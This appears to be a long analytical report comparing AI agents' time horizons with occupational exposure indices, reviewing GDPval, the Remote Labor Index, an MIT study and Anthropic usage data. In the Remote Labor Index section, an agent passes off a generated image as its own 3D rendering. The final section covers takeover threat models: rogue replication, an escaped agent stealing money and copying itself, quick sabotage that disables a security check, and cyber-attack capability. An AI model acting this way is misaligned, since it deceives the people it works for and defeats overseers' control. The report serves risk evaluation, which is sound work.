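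The test covers a single small employer, and its rubric scores can't give a time horizon without data on how long the tasks take people. The average score could also hide progress if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have learned to do, because it could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work. Hong and colleagues already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

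### The level and the trend

The estimates from OpenAI's data allow a rough test of the trend. The 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. METR's benchmark doubling times range from seven months in the original paper to 3.6 months in the latest update. If Witkin is right, growth should be much slower when measured in experts' hours. If OpenAI's estimates reflect its own researchers' hours, they give little support to that prediction, although a change in what people delegate could have produced some of the growth.

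In the same data, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to double. Naam also finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the slower growth at 80% here is the best evidence that part of the benchmark trend doesn't carry over to real work.

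Impossible requests could also explain this. If they made up 15% of all requests, the 80% horizon doubled in about seven months, and if they made up 30%, in a little over four. OpenAI could check by having people review a random sample of failed tasks and mark the ones that no competent person could have completed with the same access and instructions.

On present evidence, the growth rate of time horizons carries over to real work better than their length does. The growth rate held on messier tasks, in most of the other fields that METR examined, and probably at 50% success inside OpenAI, but the lengths differed almost everywhere. A forecaster can allow for this by starting from OpenAI's internal horizon instead of the benchmark one. Going from 2 hours 13 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 to 5 months, it would be early to mid-2028 before agents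 completed half of the week-long tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, more than a year after they reached that length on METR's benchmark.

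## Tests in which AI does tasks drawn from occupations

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have had AI do tasks from many occupations and graded the results. This approach combines the breadth of an exposure index with the practical testing of a benchmark like METR's.

### GDPval

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in those sectors. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital.

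Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and matched them to O\*NET's task statements. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the product a professional made in response, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average.

The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's product with the human one without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The blinding isn't perfect, because models' outputs have recognisable patterns and Grok's sometimes included its name. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

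In the first GDPval results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. In updated results, the best model scored roughly 74%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, has no GDPval score in its results tables, but outside testers still use the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

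Human graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, so a verdict on any single task is weak evidence. A win doesn't prove the work was usable, because graders only ranked the products. Requests also contain all the background the model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers instead of commissioning new tasks. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. The researchers sorted the projects by the categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, because O\*NET's categories suited long-term occupations better than freelance work.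 They left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators accept. Because the evaluators rejected nearly everything, their 94.4% agreement rate can't be fairly compared with GDPval's 71%. Two people who each accepted 3% of products at random would also agree 94% of the time.

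The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Many products were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted or otherwise unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. The rise is due to changes in the agents' setup as well as better models. The new agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $150 per project for Fable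 5 and $50 for the other two.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a model. It adjusted the automatic judge until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, then used it on two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing models but not for measuring how much of the work they can do.

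### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 2% on the other

The two tests gave very different results for GPT-5 within about a month of each other. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work they cover. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own test include architecture, animation, product design and audio production, which require an agent to use specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds. GPT-5 did best on plain text even within GDPval.

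The projects are also about four times as long on average, and a project fails if any essential part fails. Suppose a client orders a floor plan, a 3D model and three pictures of the same house, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of the five right. If the chances are independent, it gets all five right about 33% of the time. A test that graded the five items separately would give it an average score of 80%.

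GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different standards to judge AI work against human work. In GDPval, a model can win with a flawed report if the professional's report has worse flaws. The Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept.

Both tests cover only some kinds of work, so their scores don't measure the share of all work that AI can do. GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on conversation or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes some work that agents may be good at, such as back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web page. Replacing some of the animation projects with programming could raise the automation rate a lot without any change in the agents.

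### Does success fall with task length outside software?

Time horizons are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested this across most occupations. They started with O\*NET's tasks and used GPT-4 to remove those for which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned the remaining tasks into scenarios of about 150 words that contained everything needed for a written answer of up to 700 words. The study covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

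People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. They had no human answer to compare them with, so they judged how a manager would receive the work. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, meaning usable without edits, and 27% were 9, meaning better than an average worker's answer. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

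Success rates fall as tasks get longer in this study, but much less steeply than on METR's software tasks. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR and found that each tenfold increase in the time a human needs lowered the log odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they analyzed METR's data the same way. The table applies both slopes to a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

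| Human time for the task | Success rate, slope of 0.27 (MIT) | Success rate, slope of 1.08 (METR's data) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

A time horizon means little when the curve is this flat. The MIT curve for all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds, which is far shorter than any real task. A gain of only two percentage points in the success rate doubles the horizon. The study's doubling time of 2.7 months, compared with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, is therefore not evidence that AI is improving faster at office work than at METR's tasks. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

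They considered several explanations for the flat curve. One was that METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed the slope of METR's curve from 1.08 to 0.99. Random errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Most of METR's own estimates are within a factor of four.

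Mertens and colleagues think the difference in tasks may matter more, because METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers. But the tasks' field alone can't be the reason, because the slope in their data for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together.

The format of the test is a more likely cause. In METR's suite, a mistake early in a long task can ruin everything the agent builds on it, and the work will then fail the automatic test. The MIT study reduces a week of work to a short scenario and an answer of about a page. A manager may need that week to collect figures and talk to her staff, but the scenario already includes the figures, and nobody carries out the plan the model writes. Graders could also miss errors that would appear only when someone tried to use the answer.

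The Remote Labor Index doesn't have this weakness, because agents must deliver the finished files. Even so, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall there either as projects took humans longer, but were flat or rose slightly. Agents still couldn't complete some projects that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while they finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects, too few to rule out a gentle decline like the one in the MIT study, though a decline as steep as METR's would probably have been visible.

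Task length is a good guide to difficulty among software tasks because they are otherwise similar. Across many kinds of work, what a task requires can affect its difficulty more than how long it takes.

### Exams that models write

Hiring professionals to write and grade tasks is expensive, so del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, had models do both. They took 2,058 core O\*NET tasks from business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that a practical exam for each task would need. Only 149 tasks (7.2%) suited an exam that used just text and data and allowed the test-taker no tools.

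Most of the other 93% needed images, web access, code execution or other software that this version of the test didn't provide, so AI may still be able to do them. An exam also doesn't always test the task it's named after. One of the highest average scores, 93.1%, was for keeping up to date with equal-opportunity law, but a model can pass that exam by answering correctly about the law as it stands that day.

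For each task, a model wrote an exam with instructions, made-up data such as a company's accounts, an answer key, and a program that scored submissions. The researchers' checks passed 83% of the exams written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 16% of those written by o3. No person took the exams, so we don't know whether a competent accountant would score 60% or 95%.

Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5%. A large part of that gap came from submissions that didn't follow the required format. 49% of GPT-4o's submissions were invalid, often because the model explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. On average, about 35% of the 2024 models' submissions were invalid, compared with 5% for the 2025 models. If invalid submissions scored zero, as the published distributions suggest, the averages for valid ones were about 62% and 70%, which reduces the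 improvement from 26 points to about eight.

Whether to count the invalid submissions depends on how the AI would be used. A firm that wants the work done without supervision gets nothing from an explanation of how to do it, but an accountant might find the explanation useful. All the scores come from models that have since been replaced and that were tested without the tools current agents have. The method could still be valuable, because researchers can repeat it cheaply, but only if people in each occupation check a sample of the exams and also take the exams themselves.

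### Success in real conversations

Anthropic's records of how people use Claude cover real tasks rather than invented ones. In January, Anthropic (2026) added several new measures to its regular report on Claude usage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude read a million chats and a million transcripts of requests from other companies' software, all from November 2025. For each one, it estimated how long the task would take a person without AI and whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic (2026) built on these measures in March, using conversations from one week in February.

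Anthropic's *Economic Research* compares Claude's success at different task lengths with METR's time horizons. Like METR, Anthropic found that AI fails more often at more complex work. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, however, because Claude's users, like OpenAI's researchers, choose what to delegate and can step in when something goes wrong.

Suppose that an office has 100 four-hour tasks and Claude could do 40 of them alone. The staff know roughly what it's good at, so they give it only 50 of the tasks, including 35 that it can do. Its recorded success rate is 70%. If the staff also notice and correct mistakes in six of the 15 failures, the rate rises to 82%. An analyst who looked only at the transcripts would conclude that Claude's 50% horizon was well above four hours, even though Claude would fail 60 of the office's 100 four-hour tasks if it worked alone.

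Users can also break a long task into steps and check each one before asking for the next. The transcript then looks like one long success, even if Claude never had to do more than 20 minutes' worth of human work without guidance. The transcript also doesn't show what happens after the conversation ends. If a user pastes a formula into a spreadsheet and finds the next day that it gives the wrong totals, the conversation may still count as a success.

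### Success and time saved are different quantities

An exposure rating is a claim about a worker who has help. None of these tests measures that directly, but a simple calculation connects the two. Suppose a worker asks a model for a finished product, checks it, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. If the task takes her H hours without AI, prompting and checking take c hours, and the model succeeds with probability p, her average time is

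c + (1 − p) × H

This is at most half of H when p is at least ½ + c/H. For a seven-hour task that takes one hour to check, the model has to succeed at least 64% of the time.

We can roughly apply this to GDPval by treating a win or tie as good enough to use. At Claude Opus 4.1's score of 48%, the worker needs 4.6 hours on average and saves 34% of the time, so the task would be labeled E0. At the later score of 74%, she needs 2.8 hours and saves 60%, which passes the rubric's test.

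But suppose she can correct a failed draft in half the time it takes to start again. The model that succeeds 48% of the time then cuts her time to 2.8 hours, though its score hasn't changed. It saves her as much time as a model that succeeds 74% of the time but whose failures are worthless. And if checking takes five of the seven hours, even a model that succeeds 90% of the time saves her only 19%.

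Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval and estimated that models could save experts time and money, but they based this on a scenario rather than a timed trial. Failures can have a large effect on such estimates. The Decoder reports that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after studying how often Claude fails.

The MIT ratings show most clearly how much the share of tasks AI can help with may differ from the share it can finish. At least 90% of the answers scored 4 or higher, meaning they were useful to a worker, if sometimes only after editing, and 60% needed no editing. Counting only the answers that needed no editing would leave out every task in which AI helps without finishing the job.

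Of these tests, the MIT study could do the most to validate exposure ratings, because it covers thousands of O\*NET tasks that already have exposure labels. If E1 tasks didn't receive better answers than E2 tasks, that would be a reason to doubt the labels. The graders could also time themselves editing an answer until it was good enough to send, which would turn a score of 5 into an estimate of minutes saved. But the study can't show which tasks raters wrongly labelled E0, because GPT-4 had already filtered out most of the tasks it rated as ones AI couldn't help with.

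GDPval's blind comparisons are a good check on the rubric's equal-quality condition, and timing experts on the same tasks with and without a model could show how much time it saves. The Remote Labor Index is harder to match with O\*NET, but it can show when a worker who gets fast help with every task in a project still has to spend hours making the pieces fit together. Anthropic's conversations include corrections that are not allowed in a benchmark, so they are closer to what exposure means, as long as someone also asks the users how much time they spent.

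## Where the two measures disagree and why

GPT-4's 2023 ratings gave computer and mathematical occupations an average β of 0.74. The best agent METR measured from that year could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about five minutes. The exposure index therefore suggested that AI could already change most of a programmer's work, while the time horizon suggested it could do almost none of that work alone. Both could be right, because the measures differ in what they count, how far they can rise and how much work they cover.

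### Help and unaided completion

Suppose a repair has 20 steps, each building on the one before, and each takes a developer 12 minutes, for a total of four hours. A model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the developer spends three minutes prompting and checking at each step, and redoes the wrong ones herself, she can expect to redo one of the 20. The repair then takes her 20 × 3 + 12 = 72 minutes, a saving of 70%, so it counts as exposed.

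An agent working alone has to get all 20 steps right, and its chance of doing so is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At this accuracy, its success rate falls to 50% after 13 or 14 steps, so its time horizon for such repairs is about 2 hours 40 minutes. The same model still saves the developer most of her afternoon on the 20-step job.

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the job, that the agent never notices its mistakes, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. If the agent catches and repairs half of its mistakes before moving on, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5%, its success rate rises to 60%, and its horizon doubles to about five and a half hours. The developer's time falls only from 72 minutes to 66, and the exposure label doesn't change.

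Whether errors at different steps are independent matters just as much. Suppose the agent misunderstands 5% of jobs from the start, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it now completes 95% of jobs. Real agents' errors are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully concentrated in certain jobs. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours.

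Records of Claude's use in November 2025 show a similar gap between working with and without a person. Anthropic fitted a line to Claude's success rates at different task lengths. For single requests sent by other companies' software, the line crosses 50% at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. For chats, in which the user can correct Claude along the way, it would cross 50% at about 19 hours if extended beyond the data. Part of this gap may arise because people use the two products for different tasks. Both the success rates and the human times are Claude's own estimates.

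The measures can also disagree in the other direction. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) gives the example of reconciling a bank statement with a company's ledger. A chatbot saved little time on this, but an agent with access to both systems can do the whole task. A rater using the 2023 rubric could still have labelled the task E2, because software built on a language model would halve the time. If an agent can do a task alone and the result is quick to check, a worker with that agent saves more than half of her time. A task that an agent can complete unaided is therefore usually exposed, as long as both measures refer to the same technology, but an exposed task may still need a person's help.

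Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two Claude models rate how much of each O\*NET task a worker could hand over to an agent. When the ratings are weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2% of working time goes to tasks that agents could at least partly take over, but only 2.5% goes to tasks they could take over completely. The resulting ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and the researchers had written beforehand that anything above 0.80 would mean their index added little. By these ratings, agents could help with much more work than they could take over completely, but mostly in the same occupations.

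The 2.5% figure depends on how strictly raters treat the need for checking. In a sample of 300 tasks, people who had not seen the models' ratings put 50 in the complete-handover category. The models rated 42 of these one level lower, mostly on the grounds that a person still had to review the result.

### A score with a ceiling

A horizon that grows from five minutes to 40 hours, roughly where the best agents were in late 2026, has increased 480-fold, or doubled about nine times. β can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.74 can rise by only 0.26. GPT-4 gave mathematicians a β of 1.00 in 2023, so no improvement in AI could raise their score. The published 2023 scores are fixed, so they can't reflect any of the nine doublings.

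Rating the tasks again would help only a little, because of the 50% threshold. A four-hour repair is E1 whether a chatbot cuts it to two hours or five minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude speeds up tasks about ninefold when understanding the prompt requires a high-school education, and twelvefold when it requires a college degree. These figures may be too high because Claude again supplied the times, but even a task sped up threefold would still be E1.

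*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a finer scale. A model splits each O\*NET task into subtasks and estimates the percentage of time that AI would save at each of four stages of capability. The scale can distinguish a saving of 55% from one of 90%, but percentages have a ceiling too. If the saving rises from 90% to 99%, the score goes up by only nine points, even though the work gets done ten times faster.

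An exposure score has a ceiling because it is a share of a job, but this also lets it show how much of the job is left. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might be able to do a tenth of a developer's work or nine-tenths of it, depending on how her week is split between well-specified programming and meetings. So the exposure score for programmers can stay flat even if AI is still improving at programming, and a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that AI can help with more of a programmer's week.

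### Many occupations or a few fields

O\*NET's current version has 923 occupations with about 20 task statements each. An exposure index covers all of them, so raters can compare a nurse with a paralegal, but they see only a line or so about each task. METR's suite can't be used for that comparison because it covers only a few technical fields. However, agents carry out each task, so METR can discover that an agent starts a repair well and then breaks something else, which nobody could learn from a task statement.

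The two measures diverge when AI improves unevenly. If a company trains its next model mainly on programming, the time horizon may double while nothing changes for nurses. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* considers why people still do so many tasks that take an hour or even ten minutes, such as writing emails, when agents have much longer horizons. It concludes that this is probably mainly because horizons are specific to the fields in which they were measured.

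### The four combinations

An occupation can have a high or low exposure score, and the agents that might do its work can have long or short time horizons. METR measures horizons by field rather than by occupation, so this table uses the horizon from the nearest tested field for each occupation.

| | Long horizon | Short horizon or none |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | Software developers | Bookkeeping clerks |
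| Low exposure | Taxi drivers | Stonemasons |

The evidence is best for software developers because METR's suite consists largely of software work. Even so, researchers found much shorter horizons on tasks inside AI companies.

Bookkeeping clerks are among the 25 most exposed occupations under the usual weights, and much of their work involves operating accounting software on a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found far shorter horizons for operating a computer this way than for software tasks. Agents have improved since then, but nobody has tested them on a representative sample of bookkeeping tasks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's raters thought agents could take over at least part of every task of accounting associate professionals, a closely related group, but could completely take over only 35.5% of their work. The horizon for bookkeeping may therefore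 already be getting longer.

Taxi drivers are in the table because the two scores refer to different technologies. Under the exposure rubric, the worker has a language model and no physical tools, so driving gets E0. The long horizon comes from self-driving systems, which can drive for long stretches without a person. METR included Tesla's system in its comparison but used an entirely different method for it, so the result isn't on the same scale as the software horizons. If both scores referred only to language models, few occupations would combine low exposure with a long horizon, and those would be mostly manual jobs with one or two long computer tasks.

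Stonemasons had no exposed tasks in 2023, and the new index also gives them a score of zero. An agent without a body can't cut stone, so it has no horizon for this work. A robot might have one, but neither measure would include it.

### Converting horizons into exposure

Both measures use human time, so we might try to convert one into the other. We would give every O\*NET task a duration, use METR's curve to look up an agent's chance of completing it, and average the results over the working week.

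Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimate that actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, spend 89% of their working time on the 37% of their tasks that AI could greatly speed up. The table reduces the occupation to five tasks. Its durations and time shares are invented, except that the exposed tasks add up to 89% of the time. The agent has a 40-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples.

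| Task | Human time | Share of week | Exposed | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing claims statistics | 16 hours | 45% | Yes | 69% |
| Calculating premiums | 4 hours | 30% | Yes | 88% |
| Assessing a fund's financial soundness | 40 hours | 14% | Yes | 50% |
| Explaining contract changes to customers | 1 hour | 6% | No | 96% |
| Testifying before a public agency | 4 hours | 5% | No | 88% |

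The agent's time-weighted predicted success rate is 75%. It would be 2% if the agent had a five-minute horizon and the same slope. The converted score therefore rises as AI improves, unlike a fixed exposure score.

But the last two rows make no sense. The curve gives the agent its best result for explaining contract changes to customers, only because this takes an hour, and an 88% chance of testifying successfully. Physical work produces even stranger results. If a laundry worker takes one minute to fold a sheet, the curve gives the agent a 99.9% chance of folding it, even though the agent has no hands. We could set the chance of success for such tasks to zero, which would lower the actuary's score to 64%, but someone would first have to judge which tasks AI can do at all. Exposure raters make much the same judgement.

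O\*NET also lacks task durations, because it asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first asked a language model for durations, but when combined with O\*NET's frequencies, these added up to more hours than people work. They then had GPT-5.2 judge only which of two tasks takes longer, and used an optimization program to find durations that fit these judgments and fill a seven-hour day. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations satisfied all the conditions, so they dropped some of the comparisons.

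To check the order of the tasks, 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations ranked them too. The rank correlations between the original order and the workers' combined order were between 0.50 and 0.66, about as high as a typical individual worker's. This reasonably supports the order, but the conversion needs the actual hours, and nobody timed the tasks. If analysing the claims took 64 hours instead of 16, the agent's predicted success would fall from 69% to 40%.

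Many O\*NET tasks don't have a single duration. For example, "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" could mean writing a paragraph, a chapter or a novel. An exposure rater can give all three the same label, but an agent's chance of success would differ for each.

Mertens and colleagues came closest to a conversion that avoids these problems. Workers in their study supplied the durations and judged the models' answers, so the researchers didn't need METR's curve. But they too first needed something like an exposure rating, and only 62.6% of O\*NET tasks passed their screen for work that a language model could speed up.

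Their results are also evidence against using one curve for every field. In half of the 22 job families, success rates fell measurably as tasks got longer, but in the other half they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. In the family that includes actuaries, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by about seven percentage points. In the table above, a tenfold increase from four hours to 40 lowers it by 38 percentage points.

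Mertens and colleagues suggest that success depends on how many steps have to go right in sequence, which needn't grow in proportion to a task's length. A week spent debugging one program may involve hundreds of dependent steps, while writing 40 unrelated letters in the same time involves only short chains, so the letter writing is much easier for an agent than its length suggests.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's ratings also cast doubt on the shape of METR's curve, which only falls as tasks get longer. Their models were most likely to choose complete handover for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and less likely for shorter or longer ones. The researchers' explanation is that many very short tasks are moments within a physical activity or a conversation, which an agent can't do separately. The models also estimated how long the tasks take, so this is a pattern in the models'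 ratings rather than in agents' performance.

Anthropic has published another partial conversion, called effective AI coverage, which multiplies each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on that task in real conversations and adds up the results for each occupation. Data entry workers rank near the top although only two of their nine tasks appear in the recorded conversations, because one of the two, entering data from source documents, fills most of their day. Microbiologists rank lower than a count of tasks would suggest, because the half of their tasks that appear do not include the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

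This measure doesn't use METR's curve, but it relies on other assumptions. It counts a task that nobody brings to Claude as one Claude can't do. Users also corrected Claude in many of the conversations, so the score combines work Claude did with their help and work it did unaided. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent could do the job alone.

Even accurate success rates for individual tasks couldn't simply be added up to give the share of a job that AI can do, because a worker may be unable to finish anything until the slowest task is done. When Anthropic assumed that tasks within an occupation are hard to substitute for one another, its forecast of how much AI would raise annual US productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points to between 0.7 and 0.9, before accounting for failures.

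To convert soundly between the two measures, researchers would therefore need to time workers and test AI agents in every field, and judge which tasks require a body, a licence or a person's presence. They would then be measuring directly what the conversion was meant to calculate.

### Which measure to use

A labour ministry needs to compare all occupations, so it has to use an exposure index, preferably one weighted by working time. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks this way, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed. Bookkeeping clerks, customer service representatives and telemarketers were among those that left the list, and actuaries, economists and computer programmers were among those that joined it. A ministry that planned retraining from the old list would therefore help different people than one that used the new list. The ministry could use time horizons to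 decide when to have tasks rated again, since a large rise in them is a sign that the exposure labels are out of date.

An employer's choice between the two measures depends on whether a person will stay responsible for each step. A hospital whose radiologists must read every scan and sign every report can start from exposure scores, then time a few radiologists with and without the software. A company that wants an agent to repair its billing system overnight needs a time horizon for similar work, measured in its own employees' hours and at a success rate it can accept. The agent from the 20-step example would save 70% of the developer's time if she stayed on the job, but if it worked alone, the repair would fail on most nights.

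A safety evaluator who wants to know what an agent could do without human help should start with time horizons. Programmers' exposure scores were already high when agents could barely complete tasks on their own that take a person five minutes, so an evaluator could not have used those scores to predict anything agents have learned to do since.

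## Which measure better tracks dangerous autonomy

To get early warning of an agent that could steal money, rent servers with it and run copies of itself there, evaluators need a measure that meets four conditions. It must test what an agent does without help, because nobody will correct the mistakes of an agent that has escaped. It must cover the abilities the plan requires, such as breaking into accounts and keeping servers running. The score must rise well before an agent can carry out the whole plan, so that people have time to respond. And a low score must be good evidence that no agent can carry out the plan yet.

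| Condition | Time horizons | Exposure indices |
|---|---|---|
| Tests action without help | Yes | No |
| Covers the abilities that harm requires | Partly: software and cybersecurity, but little that involves people who resist | Partly: nearly all legal work, but only in one-line statements |
| Rises before the danger arrives | Yes, if evaluators can test models before companies use them internally | Rose by 2023 and then had little room left |
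| Rules danger out when low | Yes, until agents complete the longest tasks in the suite | In principle, but the relevant scores are already high |

Exposure indices do better on the second condition than one might expect. O\*NET doesn't list crimes like burglary, but most of a criminal plan is ordinary work such as writing software, renting servers and paying invoices. Raters have judged all of these tasks, but only on whether AI could help a person do them.

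Programmers' exposure scores were already high in 2023, so they offered no reassurance about dangerous autonomy. Low scores would have been reassuring, because a model that can't help a programmer halve the time for any of her tasks is unlikely to write an attack program by itself.

Time horizons were still short in 2023 and have grown fairly steadily since, which makes them more useful as a warning. Nguyen and Fithian cite Steinhardt, who writes about AI safety and compares time horizons to the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The curve gave governments a common picture of how fast the problem was growing, though it didn't show how much damage a given concentration would do. Evaluators have gone further and used time horizons to argue that particular models were safe.

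### How METR argued from a horizon to low risk

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It concluded that further development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous, provided no successor improved on GPT-5 by more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. Three months later, METR set out its thresholds and reasoning in a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

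METR looked for two abilities that it considers precursors of an AI takeover. One is automating AI research, which it defined as making researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise causing a very rapid rise in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down. If AI has neither ability, METR thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low.

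METR first measured the model's horizon, then estimated how long the horizon of OpenAI's models could become within six months, using high estimates of both the current horizon and its growth. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days before release. The worst case was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

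In the last step, METR had to rely on judgement to decide whether an agent with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous. Suppose a change to a program takes a researcher ten hours to write. If she needs more than one hour to review and correct an agent's version, she can't work ten times as fast, even if the agent writes it instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents that need almost no checking, and METR did not expect that from agents that would still fail half of 20-hour tasks.

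Rogue replication seemed even further off. An agent would have to run a complex operation while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it, and agents at the time made catastrophic mistakes when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party.

METR assessed the risk that GPT-5 would sabotage work inside an AI company, but left most of this topic out of its report on the model's successor. It had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. No time horizon could have settled the question, because sabotage can be quick. A programmer needs about a minute to add a line that disables a security check. Whether an agent could do the same depends on its access to the code and how carefully people review its work.

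METR's forecast held for OpenAI but would have been too low for the industry. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, had a horizon of 11.3 hours under the usual scoring. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on the revised suite in February, and the best agents have since gone well past 20 hours.

METR had said only that 20 hours was below the level it would worry about, and it never specified that level. Once horizons passed 20 hours, the argument for low risk no longer applied, but this didn't show that agents had become dangerous. Evaluators had no agreed threshold for raising an alarm.

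### Task length in cyberattacks

METR's suite tests general software skills, so it tests most dangerous abilities only indirectly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea directly to hacking. Each task in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) requires an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It reports horizons at 80% success, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

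In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Other evaluators found similar growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, used METR's method and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that software horizons at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The task suites differ, so the similar results make it less likely that the fast growth is an artifact of one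 suite.

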